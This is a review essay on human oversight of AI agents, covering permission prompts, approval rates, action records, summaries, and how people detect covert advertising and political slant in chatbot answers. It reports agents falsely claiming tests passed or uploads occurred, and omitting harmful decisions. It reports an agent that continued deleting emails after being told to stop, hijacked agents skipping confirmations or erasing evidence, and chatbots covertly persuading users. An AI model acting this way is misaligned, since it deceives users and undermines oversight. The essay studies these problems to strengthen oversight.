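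In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise an agent on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely they involved the person. The strategy affected how many problematic actions people were exposed to more reliably than it affected their ability to correct the ones they could see. The agent took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but users did not become correspondingly better at intervening during the run.

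Reviewing an agent's plan first can protect a user even if she doesn't get better at noticing problems. Suppose an agent would take 20 problematic actions and its user stops a quarter of them, so 15 go through. If reviewing the plan first cuts the 20 to 12 and she still stops a quarter, 9 go through. Someone who counted only the problems that went through would wrongly conclude that she had become more observant.

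A plan protects the user only if the agent follows it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that even experienced developers tend to trust a plan to show what the agent will do. This trust is most clearly misplaced when an assistant is hijacked, because the agent may not open the page containing the hidden instruction until after the user has approved the plan. Someone who has just approved a sensible plan might also watch the work less carefully, although Chen and colleagues' results neither confirm nor rule this out.

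They also found in interviews that people intervened when they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement, and that having a stop button was not enough. This is the main argument for permission prompts, which mark such moments by halting the assistant's work.

### How a permission prompt works

The most dependable prompts come from software that sits between the agent and its tools. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built such a program. When an agent tries to use a tool, for example to make a payment, the program checks the tool against a set of rules. It then passes the command on, blocks it, or shows the user a prompt and holds the command until the user approves it.

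In other systems, the model itself has to detect when a step needs the user's confirmation. Operator's policy is to request confirmation before sensitive steps such as placing an order or sending an email. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, it also stopped before creating an account or sharing a location. Four agents that the researchers assembled from general-purpose language models had no such policy and never requested confirmation.

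A user's own instruction to ask first is even weaker. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. The model processes such an instruction as more text, and no separate mechanism enforces it. For the same reason, a prompt injection might cause a model to skip a confirmation that depends on its own judgement.

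Which actions should trigger a prompt is partly a matter of judgement. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a prompt when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the task's ordinary scope. It also recommends separate rules for transferring money, deleting things, handling passwords, changing permissions and messaging other people. Software sometimes fails to recognise these actions correctly. Yan's program used a language model to classify tools from their names and descriptions. In a simulation in which the user had forbidden a whole category of action, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the share of needless interruptions to 7%.

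The prompt usually describes the action and lets the user allow or refuse it. Yan's version described the action in plain language, giving the amount, the recipient or the data involved, and put technical names behind an icon. Participants in the dark-pattern study wanted to know more, such as whether the agent had looked for hidden fees or read the privacy terms. Without that information, a person approving a purchase can check the price but can't tell what the agent overlooked.

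The person who sees the confirmation prompt may not be the person who gave the assistant the task. According to Microsoft's prerelease documentation, its computer-using agent sends these prompts to whoever is named as supervisor in the settings. A supervisor other than the user might know more about security but would know less about what the user wanted.

### How often people approve

Yan ran an experiment with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry, so it is one of the few studies of prompts with a nearly lay sample. The participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The assigned tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

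One group of 34 people received an approval prompt for every action. They approved 40.3% of the overreach and about 94% of the required actions. If a refusal counts as noticing, they noticed 59.7% of the overreach and raised false alarms on about 6% of the required actions, for a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 1.8. By this rough measure, people distinguish overreach from required actions fairly well when a plainly worded prompt stops the work for each action.

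However, users can notice an unexpected action and still approve it. Thirty of the 34 approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would be glad of. Excluding the call, the approval rate for overreach falls to 32%. About a third approved reading recent bank transactions, and a fifth approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Some may have wanted these actions, and no real money or privacy was at stake. Others probably clicked "approve" without noticing what the action was, but the approval rate alone doesn't show how many were in each group.

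Approval rates from products in daily use are higher. In a 2026 engineering post about automatic approval, Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of these users are developers. The figure doesn't prove that people approve without reading. If Yan's participants kept the same habits and only one action in 100 were overreach, they would approve about 94% of all prompts while still refusing most of the overreach. To show that approving prompts has become routine, a study would have to insert actions that users ought to refuse and test whether users refuse them less often as they gain experience.

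*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, another Anthropic report from 2026, found that new users of Claude Code let it work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. With experience, users seem to stop checking every step and instead intervene when something looks wrong.

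This may be a sensible way to supervise, but the data can't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments or how many problems occurred without one. Experienced users may also attempt harder jobs that go wrong more often. Above all, a developer can usually recognise a bad change to a program. A lay user who copied them in approving everything would give up the prompts without having the skill that might make up for losing them.

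### Many prompts or a few

Mitchell and colleagues argue that too many approval prompts defeat their purpose. Users approve them to keep the agent moving and eventually stop reading them, which the researchers call approval fatigue. The agent also produces text faster than anyone can review it. They add that, as the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, operators of a reliable machine gradually lose the skill and awareness they need when it fails. They recommend friction, meaning deliberate obstacles that make users stop and think before important decisions.

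The supervision studies give some support for using a few well-placed prompts. Tang and colleagues observed that participants almost always examined the agent's action when a prompt explicitly asked them to, but otherwise mostly accepted what it did. But much of the evidence for approval fatigue comes from programmers' accounts of their own work and from older research on automation. Lay users probably experience fatigue too, but this evidence doesn't show how quickly it sets in.

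Yan's experiment also tested the effect of showing fewer prompts. For a second group of 44 people, a language model had reviewed the 18 actions in advance, allowed eight automatically, and left the other 10 to the participant. Those 10 included all seven cases of overreach. Participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 in the group asked about every action. Even so, they approved 46.1% of the overreach, slightly more than the 40.3% in the other group.

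Cutting the number of prompts therefore saved some time but didn't visibly improve people's decisions. This suggests that people approve overreach for reasons other than tiredness, including that the action sounds helpful. A well-timed prompt can't correct that unless it also makes clear that the task never called for the action. The argument about fatigue may still hold, because 18 prompts in an 11-minute session are too few to wear anyone down, and the group with fewer prompts might well do better over months of daily use.

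Yan's reviewing model flagged every case of overreach, but software in ordinary use would miss some, and the same caveat applies to HAT-Lab's interrupting alert. Users who had come to rely on prompts might then assume nothing was wrong when no prompt appeared.

A third group of 35 people set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was working. They approved 66.8% of the overreach they were prompted about. Including the actions that their rules blocked or allowed automatically, they stopped 40% of all overreach, compared with about 60% in the group that approved each action separately.

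That comparison is less reliable than the one between the first two groups, because Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment. People who chose "ask" may have felt they had already taken a precaution and so been less careful when the prompt arrived, but the study did not test this explanation. All three groups reported a high sense of control, and their ratings did not show that the people who wrote their own rules had let the most overreach through.

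## Checking afterwards what an assistant did

After an assistant finishes a job, a user who wasn't watching can still check the result, such as the basket with the teapot in it. She can also read the assistant's closing summary of its work and, if there is an action record, go through it step by step.

The basket would show a second teapot but not the message to her sister. The model writes the closing message and may leave things out. The action record may contain everything, but the message to her sister could be one line among dozens of clicks and page loads.

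A record's reliability also depends on what produced it. Software outside the model can log each command as it runs, and the model can't influence that log. But the records users see often include descriptions written by the model, which can contain errors, like anything else it writes.

Many people check only the result. In the interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, one regular user said they looked through little of a coding agent's work unless something had gone wrong. Checking only the result saves time, but it misses the many unexpected actions that leave the result intact.

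### What assistants leave out of their summaries

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' closing messages with software logs from real programming sessions. In the 5,115 sessions that had both, the message mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions.

That figure sounds worse than it is, because the researchers matched each claim in the closing message to at most one action. A typical session had 59 actions and a closing message with four claims, so the message could cover no more than 7% of the actions even if every claim was true. A message that listed all 59 would be useless as a summary. Users need the message to mention the actions that matter to them, and the study did not measure whether it did.

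It did find that summaries were almost equally incomplete whether or not the work was good. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the summary left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions. An incomplete summary is therefore a weak sign of poor work.

On average, agents abandoned about 28% of the steps they had planned. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its closing message tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. The researchers compared only broad types of action, such as reading or writing files, so this doesn't show that the messages misstated particular facts. Still, when a user has approved a plan beforehand, a closing message that matches the plan is weak evidence that the agent followed it.

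Some closing messages contained claims that the log did not support. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files without running any tests. Another claimed to have uploaded its changes to a shared server, but the log showed no upload. Similarly, a shopping assistant might say "Your sister's present is on its way" when it had never placed the order. Users also complain about such reports on forums.

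It is unclear how common these claims are. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found a supporting action for 36. They had chosen the 99 to include different verdicts from an automatic checker, so this is not an estimate for all summaries. The checker rated 35.3% of all claims as unsupported, but it agreed so poorly with the hand checks that the researchers drew no conclusion from that figure. An unsupported claim may still be true, for example if the developer uploaded the changes outside the logged session.

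A summary can also mislead by leaving out one decision that changes what the result means. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex five research tasks adapted from documented problems. In one, examples meant for testing a model got into its training data and made its score appear to improve. In another, a check of an online service passed because the program had reused an old response instead of contacting the service. Codex did not disclose the key issue in any of the five tasks until the researchers added software that made it review its own work. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so the results don't show how often such omissions happen.

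*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) does report rates for one kind of omission, in which an agent carries out a harmful request without telling the user about the problem. The researchers gave agents simulated office errands that would harm someone if carried out as requested, such as booking a 40 °C hot tub session for a pregnant client whose record advised against water that hot. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed the harmful errand without mentioning the problem in 76.7% of runs without extended reasoning and 50.3% with it. For another version of the model, also with reasoning, the figure was 14.5%. In each of the three set-ups, the agent completed the errand and mentioned the problem in fewer than 2% of runs.

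A user who relied on the closing message would therefore have missed almost all the harm these agents did. But the rates apply only to DeepSeek's models. In the same tests, the proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed the harmful errand in at most 3.6% of runs, so they rarely had such harm to disclose.

### Reading the action record

If the summary is unreliable, users can read the record instead. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in three studies, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who knew something about agents. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies. All three studies used Magentic-UI, a web agent that lists its steps with explanations and screenshots.

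In the first study, participants ran three errands at once and could step in at any time. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

In the failed pizza order, the record stated that the agent had added three items to the basket, but the basket contained only two. The participant read the record, believed it, and missed the error, which looking at the basket would have revealed.

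The aquarium errors came from choices the agent made without asking. In six attempts, it could not find the child's ticket price and estimated one. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching. A third participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

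Nine of the 12 complained that the record was wordy or repetitive, or that its steps were hard to understand. Most also wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, which makes a long record harder to use. One said that if he didn't check immediately, "it's hard for me to go back."

The researchers therefore designed three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's main steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what the task required, followed by a list of the agent's assumptions. In the second study, participants used all three to judge answers the agent had already produced.

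| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display was tested on a different set of three tasks, so the checklist may have done best only because its tasks were easier. The participants' explanations are more informative than this comparison. Half of the participants accepted a wrong answer at least once because the agent's general approach made sense. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable." A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps without showing how badly the agent carried out each one.

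For the third study, the researchers added the checklist and assumptions to the full record and linked each item to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the redesigned one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are derived from the averages the paper reports for each group of answers.

| | Original display | Redesigned display |
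|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The redesign did not help participants catch any more errors. Their accuracy rose only because they raised two fewer false alarms. They found errors faster, but with so few participants that difference could be due to chance. The clearest change was in their confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, though even that change was only slightly larger than chance would readily explain.

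The researchers suggest that the green ticks beside completed requirements may have been reassuring. They had made the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick if the agent claimed to have met it, whether or not it had. Presenting an agent's false claims in a neat checklist can make them more convincing.

These participants also worked under better conditions than most users do. They knew their job was to judge the answer, and they could use a browser freely, so many of them redid the task themselves. Even so, they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

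### When nothing looks wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* shows more precisely where such checks fail. In its main experiment, 36 people aged 19 to 35 worked with a coding agent on short programming tasks. All knew some Python. Six rated themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced.

Each participant did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a visible failure and one with a silent failure. Participants had to run automatic checks on every program and could not hand it in until it passed. The checks detected the visible failures, which a comment also pointed out, but not the silent ones. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, so a program could pass and still be incorrect.

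One task was to add up customers' bills, and the faulty program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with cancelled charges, although it sounds relevant. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the fault at once, because the total should be zero.

The researchers had usable outcomes for 71 tasks with silent failures and traced each one through the stages below. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three programs had really performed.

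| Stage reached | All tasks (71) | Round 1 (36) | Round 2 (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Evaluated a relevant risk | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed it by another route | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total fixed | 28 (39.4%) | 10 (27.8%) | 18 (51.4%) |

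Of the 28 fixes, 26 came at the end of the main sequence. The other two came by the other route, in which participants fixed the fault without first testing a relevant risk, for instance by reading and editing the program directly.

Participants did extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, so laziness explains very little of the failure. They left 43 faults unfixed, mostly because they checked the wrong thing. In 29 of those tasks they never evaluated a relevant risk, and in five more they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the fault. In another five they misread evidence that was on the screen, and in the last four they recognised the fault but failed to fix it.

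Asking the agent to check its own work often did not help. Some participants told it to handle unusual cases or to write tests, then ran the tests without working out what they covered. These users had not judged for themselves what might be wrong, although this process feels like checking.

Participants rarely knew that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unfixed fault (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the fault. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though users get no sign that a hard-to-find fault needs the extra five minutes.

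Participants did extra checking about as often in the second round as in the first, so the improvement came from better-aimed checks. One participant said that failing a task he thought he had done well made him suspect "a trap in the questions". But everyone saw their results between the rounds, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of this feedback from that of practice. In everyday use, a person who misses a silent failure usually gets no such feedback. Learning that they had been wrong did not noticeably lower participants' confidence in the second round.

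#### How visible failures compare

The researchers report that participants readily identified visible failures, but give no fix rate to compare with the 39.4%. Such a rate would mean little, because participants couldn't hand in a program until it passed the checks and so had to deal with any visible failure. In ordinary life, an error message usually shows people what is wrong without forcing them to deal with it.

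A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only until the assistant next gets a task right. When a silent failure came in the task right after a visible one, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with a correct program came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers treat the pattern as suggestive.

#### What carries over to lay users

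These percentages are specific to the study's tasks and participants. The success rate ranged from 8% for the hardest fault to 75% for the easiest, so a different set of faults would have given a different overall result. It also rose with programming skill, from 16.7% for beginners to 57.1% for advanced programmers. People who can't read code at all would presumably have done worse than the beginners.

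But lay users don't usually ask an assistant for a Python program. Someone who asks it to buy her sister a birthday present knows her sister's taste and her own budget better than a programmer would, and she needs no training to see that the basket contains two teapots instead of one. For errands like this, she may be better placed to check what the assistant did than the participants were.

The sequence of stages is more likely to apply generally, because it doesn't depend on programming. To discover that an assistant has messaged her sister, a user has to suspect that it might send messages, look in the right folder, and realise that she didn't write the message. Checking the basket again is equivalent to rerunning the supplied example.

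She also lacks the written list of requirements that each participant could compare with the program, because nobody writes down everything an assistant should not do while buying a teapot.

### Showing the evidence instead of the full log

Much of an action record is of no use for checking an answer. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 records of web agents' actions. The agents took an average of 12.3 steps and visited 5.2 pages per task, but a person needed only about three of the steps and two of the pages to check the answer. The other steps were mostly scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

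HANSEL is a program that uses a language model to select from the record the pages on which the answer depends. It then opens live copies of them, restores the agent's searches and filters, and highlights the relevant parts in red. If the agent looked for flats in the wrong town, for example, the user can see the town's name in the search box, correct it and get new results without starting again.

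The selection included 86% of the pages that human reviewers considered necessary, but about a fifth of the selected pages were unnecessary.

Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL with 14 people from a large university. Half had backgrounds in computing or engineering, and the others in fields such as business and law. Eight had never used an AI system's agent mode, so this group was somewhat closer to lay users than the technology employees in the Magentic-UI studies. Each participant checked eight answers from an agent, half of them wrong, and submitted the answers they believed were correct. They used HANSEL to check four of the answers. For the other four, they used an ordinary display that showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Participants could see the full record with either display.

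| | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Correct final answer when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average time for correctly completed tasks | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Effort in correctly completed tasks (out of 7) | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Average confidence (out of 7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |

HANSEL made checking faster and easier, and both differences were statistically significant. Accuracy also improved, but the gain was not statistically significant. Participants gave a wrong final answer in nine of the 28 tasks where the agent had made an error, yet their average confidence with HANSEL was above 6 out of 7. Some checked only that the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether it had taken them correctly.

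The third Magentic-UI study, by a different team using a different method, found much the same pattern. In both studies, people felt surer of their judgement without clearly judging better, though both studies were too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. A company that evaluated its action records by asking users how confident they felt would therefore probably choose the wrong design.

### Records that make an unrequested step stand out

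All these displays help a user decide whether an answer is right, but a display that is good for this can be bad for finding out whether the assistant did anything else.

HANSEL would probably hide the message to the sister, because it discards pages that did not contribute to the final answer and the assistant did not need to write to anyone to put the teapot in the basket. Discarding these pages is sensible for checking an answer, but unrequested steps often contribute nothing to the answer. The checklist has a similar weakness, because it covers only what the task required. It could show a green tick for every requirement even if the assistant had also sent the message.

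The list of assumptions comes closer to showing unexpected actions, since it includes choices that the user never made. Participants in the second Magentic-UI study praised it, and two used it to find errors. However, it contained only choices that affected the answer, so it too would omit a message the assistant sent while working.

A full log contains the unrequested step, but the step is hard to find, even for software. Sun and colleagues gave eight language models the logs of 100 real programming sessions in which the user had later objected to something the agent did. The best model pointed to a relevant piece of evidence in 55% of the sessions when given the original log, and the best result was 61% with a version that grouped related steps together. A lay user who spends a few minutes on such a log is unlikely to do better.

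Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose marking the steps that did not appear in the agent's plan. On its own, this would mark far too many steps, most of them harmless, such as opening another page. By their measure, 87% of what agents did had no counterpart in the plan, largely because plans list far fewer steps than the work takes.

Sorting steps by their consequences looks more promising. Of the 355,942 actions in the same programming logs, only 0.3% matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole folder. The share would be different for shopping or email, but there too an assistant reads and clicks far more often than it sends, pays or deletes. A record could put the few steps with lasting effects at the top and leave the rest in a log underneath. For the birthday present, it might read:

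- Added one teapot to your basket (£32)
- Sent a message to your sister
- Paid £32 with your saved card
- Saved a note about your sister's tastes

A user needs no technical knowledge to see that she asked for only the first change on the list. The list would still omit the search of her inbox, because reading an email changes nothing, so it would also have to include any private information the assistant opened.

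Software would have to compile this list from the commands that actually ran. If the model wrote it, the list could contain the same kind of error as the pizza record, or leave out the step that mattered. The assistant must also be unable to edit the list. Otherwise a hijacked assistant could delete the evidence of what it did, as the one in the *Are You Sure?* email job did.

The closest evidence that such a list might work is Yan's experiment with permission prompts. Participants who were asked about every action refused about 60% of those that overreached. A line in a list is easier to ignore than a prompt that stops the work, so people would probably notice a smaller share. None of the three user studies of records included an unrequested step for participants to find, so they can't show how much smaller.

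## Noticing advertising and slant inserted into answers

Suppose a user asks an assistant only for advice on which teapot to buy for under £40. The assistant praises one brand, gives two others half a sentence each, and takes no action. A company may have paid for that recommendation, or a hidden line on a review page may have caused it. In either case, the only sign is in the answer, because the user's basket, bank statement and action record look normal.

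To recognise slant in an answer, a user would need to know what the assistant would have written without it, and she never sees that version. Asking again helps little if the same instructions shape the second reply. In *A User Study on the Acceptance of Native Advertising in Generative IR*, Zelch, Hagen and Potthast (2024) showed people recipes that a language model had rewritten to include a branded ingredient. Without the original recipe to compare, one reader called the Maggi seasoning "an obvious advert", while another thought the recipe required it.

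People may also lose track of what they thought to begin with. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people writing with an opinionated assistant stop drawing ideas from memory and instead judge and develop the ideas it offers. Users can check a summary against the original, but *First Impressions* (2026) cites evidence that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links that follow.

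### Adverts woven into replies

According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began piloting adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. These programmes make it more important to know whether people recognise an advert inside a reply, although they are public and are not evidence of hidden promotion.

In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot resembling ChatGPT that worked products into its answers. They recruited 179 people in the United States through Prolific and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. Nearly all had used ChatGPT before. Participants did four tasks, such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, and then used the chatbot freely for three minutes. About a third saw no adverts, a third saw unlabelled adverts, and a third saw adverts with a small "Sponsored"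 link in the corner of the reply. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half the weaker GPT-3.5.

The chatbot advertised about eight times per conversation. In the four groups with adverts, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but these percentages overstate how many recognised the advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn mentioned and assumed they were there because they were popular and trustworthy, which was a reasonable guess because ordinary chatbot answers name brands too.

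About half of the people given the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it. The question was about the link, although the paper's introduction presents the result as the share who noticed no adverts at all. Only three or four people clicked the link (the paper gives both numbers), while about 18 asked the chatbot about the advertising. Asking is natural in a conversation, but it is a poor check because the chatbot that answers has instructions to advertise. One participant complained that the chatbot had first denied being paid.

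Participants rated the chatbot before the questionnaire mentioned advertising. Among those using GPT-4o, the group with unlabelled adverts found it more credible and helpful than the group without adverts. Some people mistook product links for references, and one said the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources." The version with labelled adverts scored lower than the one with unlabelled adverts. Each group had only about 30 people, so the size of these differences is uncertain. Still, there is no sign that unlabelled adverts made people trust the GPT-4o chatbot less.

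Zelch and colleagues had participants read finished answers instead of chatting. Before the researchers disclosed the adverts, 60 of 175 participants (34%) mentioned advertising in a comment box. Others may have noticed without writing it down, so this is a minimum for these texts. Some of the texts were not subtle. One answer about organising a dinner party named about ten brands, and a reader dismissed it as "obviously paid sponsorship". Some readers found a single mention of Samsung at the end of an answer odd, but another participant who was shown adverts "didn't realise until it was pointed out".

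Readers seem to notice adverts mainly when they don't fit, a cue that well-matched adverts lack. The students interviewed by Seymour and colleagues likewise suspected paid placement when a result looked out of place.

### When the assistant has a product to sell

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured what people chose as well as what they noticed. Their 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers in the United States, picked a book they expected to receive. The researchers secretly chose a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better than the rest. Some participants used a search page, and the others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models.

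| How the researchers promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

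The detection score is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. People who reported no bias scored zero, so the score is close to an identification rate.

With the persuasive chatbot, 22.3% of participants said they had perceived any bias, and the books they named were sponsored 80.1% of the time. Most failures therefore occurred because participants did not suspect bias. Every group had sponsored books, so there is no true false alarm rate, but the rate for the chatbot with neutral descriptions is a rough substitute. The published figures imply that about 10% of its users reported bias. Using that rate, sensitivity (d′) was only about 0.5 for the persuasive chatbot and about 0.25 for the covert one, where 14.6% reported bias.

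The models seldom invented facts. They wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and they often attached caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. Making the alternatives look worse predicted people's choices better than praising the sponsored book did, although the researchers did not vary these techniques experimentally. Flat descriptions are also harder for shoppers to discount than gushing praise, because shoppers can't easily tell that a rival book deserved a livelier description.

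The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels and a warning could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with no reduction as well as with one of about 12 percentage points. The two groups also came from separate studies, run a few weeks apart. The detection score of 35.1% in the labelled group may leave out some people who noticed the labels. A person who had read "Sponsored" beside a book might still answer that the chatbot was unbiased because it had been open about the sponsorship. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments.

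Users can sometimes get the missing comparison by asking for it. *Just Ask for a Table* tested language models without human participants and found that the best of four short user prompts cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models. For two OpenAI models, the rate fell to zero. But users who suspect nothing have little reason to type such a prompt.

### Slanted writing help and political chatbots

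A political slant can be harder to spot than a product, because it may consist only of which arguments the assistant offers. In an early test by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote about whether social media is good for society while an assistant suggested text favouring one side. Among the 1,000 who had an opinionated assistant, 34% of those who already shared its view thought it had affected their argument, compared with about 20% of those who didn't. People who agreed with the assistant also accepted more of its suggestions, so the gap may partly reflect their heavier use of it.

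Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026. In two experiments with a total of 2,582 people, participants' attitudes moved towards the position of the assistant completing their sentences. They moved less when people read the same suggestions as static text. Most were unaware of the bias, and PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that most participants completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced them. Warning people before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift.

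In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), students wrote essays recommending careers. Those who used a gender-biased assistant were nearly four times as likely as those who used a neutral one to recommend an occupation that matched the gender stereotype. No student in either group (42 in one, 41 in the other) reported unusual suggestions. Zero out of 42 is compatible with a true noticing rate of up to about 8%.

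People resist some biased text. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026), participants who did not know the source of the statements agreed more with unbiased statements about gender than with biased ones. But rejecting a biased sentence is easier than recognising a pattern across several reasonable suggestions.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, found a much higher detection rate. They had 299 American Democrats and Republicans discuss obscure policies and a city budget with versions of GPT-3.5, an older model, that they had instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public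 safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

When asked directly whether the model was biased, 54% of participants who had used a biased version answered "likely" or "definitely" yes. This figure can't be compared with the lower rates in the other experiments, because the question raised the possibility of bias. Someone choosing at random among the two yes and two no options would answer yes half the time, and the researchers did not use the neutral group's answers to calculate a false-alarm rate. The neutral version was also an imperfect baseline, because it moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on the liberal topics.

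The experiment offers slight evidence that knowledge of AI helps people resist slant. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people shifted less on the conservative topics, and two parts of the budget task showed weaker signs of the same effect. The researchers ran several such comparisons, measured knowledge only by self-rating, and describe the result as a hypothesis to test. In HAT-Lab, technical expertise gave no visible protection.

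### Seeing the slant and going along with it

People who never notice a slant, people who notice but don't mind, and people who notice and are swayed anyway can all make the same choice. The difference matters because a more visible label could help only the first group.

Some people don't mind learning that an AI's answers promoted something to them. After Zelch and colleagues revealed the adverts, average ratings of how informative the GPT-4 answers were fell only from 5.0 to 4.9 out of 6 for general questions, and stayed at 5.3 for recipes. When Salvi and colleagues told participants which books they had promoted, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. Only about a third had kept the book before being told, so the drop was roughly one in seven of them. The rest may have liked the book regardless of how they came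 to choose it.

People object more strongly to the general idea of adverts in chatbot answers. In a survey of 48 people for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 64.6% called such adverts unacceptable. Many of Tang and Sun's participants also called chatbot advertising manipulative or intrusive when it came up in the questionnaire, including people who had rated the chatbot highly minutes earlier.

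*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) tested whether writers accept distortion because they don't know about it. Without a warning, 57.8% preferred the AI system's version of their paragraph to their own. In another experiment with 669 people, pop-up warnings that AI may distort a writer's views did not reliably change this preference or make people edit the text more. The researchers conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers accept distortion. But some writers may have believed the warning and still not noticed the distortion in their own paragraph.

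Biased answers can also influence people who recognise the bias. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, participants who identified the bias shifted their views about as much as those who didn't, although the study may have been too small to detect a difference. People who had moved towards the model's position may also have become less inclined to call the model biased, which would distort the comparison.

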